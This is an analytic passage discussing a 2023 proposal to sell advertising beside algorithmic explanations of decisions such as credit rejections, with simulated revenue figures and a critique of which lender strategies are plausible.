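Advertising could give firms a reason to choose poor explanations. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) proposes a platform on which advertisers bid to appear beside an explanation. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got an interview if she had known how to program in Python, and show her an advertisement for a Python course. Greene and colleagues think the advertising income could persuade more firms to offer explanations, which few consumers now receive.

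They also describe how advertising could corrupt the advice. Suppose the applicant could get an interview either by learning Python or by taking an MBA. If business schools pay more for advertising, the employer earns more by recommending the MBA, which takes her far more time and money.

Greene and colleagues simulated several such strategies on the German credit data and scaled the results to their estimate of 75.5 million credit card applications a year in the United States. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for some features as for others, and that rejected applicants would click more often than accepted ones.

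| Lender's strategy | Simulated advertising revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | $4.5 million |
| Prefer explanations with valuable features | $9.4 million |
| Add an unnecessary valuable feature | $11.2 million |
| Reject more applicants | $14.7 million |
| Reject more applicants and add a valuable feature | $45.1 million |

The last two rows are the least plausible, though they look the most alarming. The revenue figures imply that the stricter model rejects about 66% of applicants instead of 12%. Even with the unnecessary feature added, the lender gains only about 84 cents for each extra person it turns away. Greene and colleagues do not subtract the profit the lender would have made by lending to those people, and one good customer is probably worth much more than 84 cents.

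The second and third strategies are more worrying because they cost the lender almost nothing. The lender makes the same lending decisions and changes only what it tells people. An applicant would have little chance of noticing, since she sees only one of the explanations the lender could have given. The disclosure rule that Barocas and colleagues propose would help here only if lenders also had to reveal what they earn from each recommendation.
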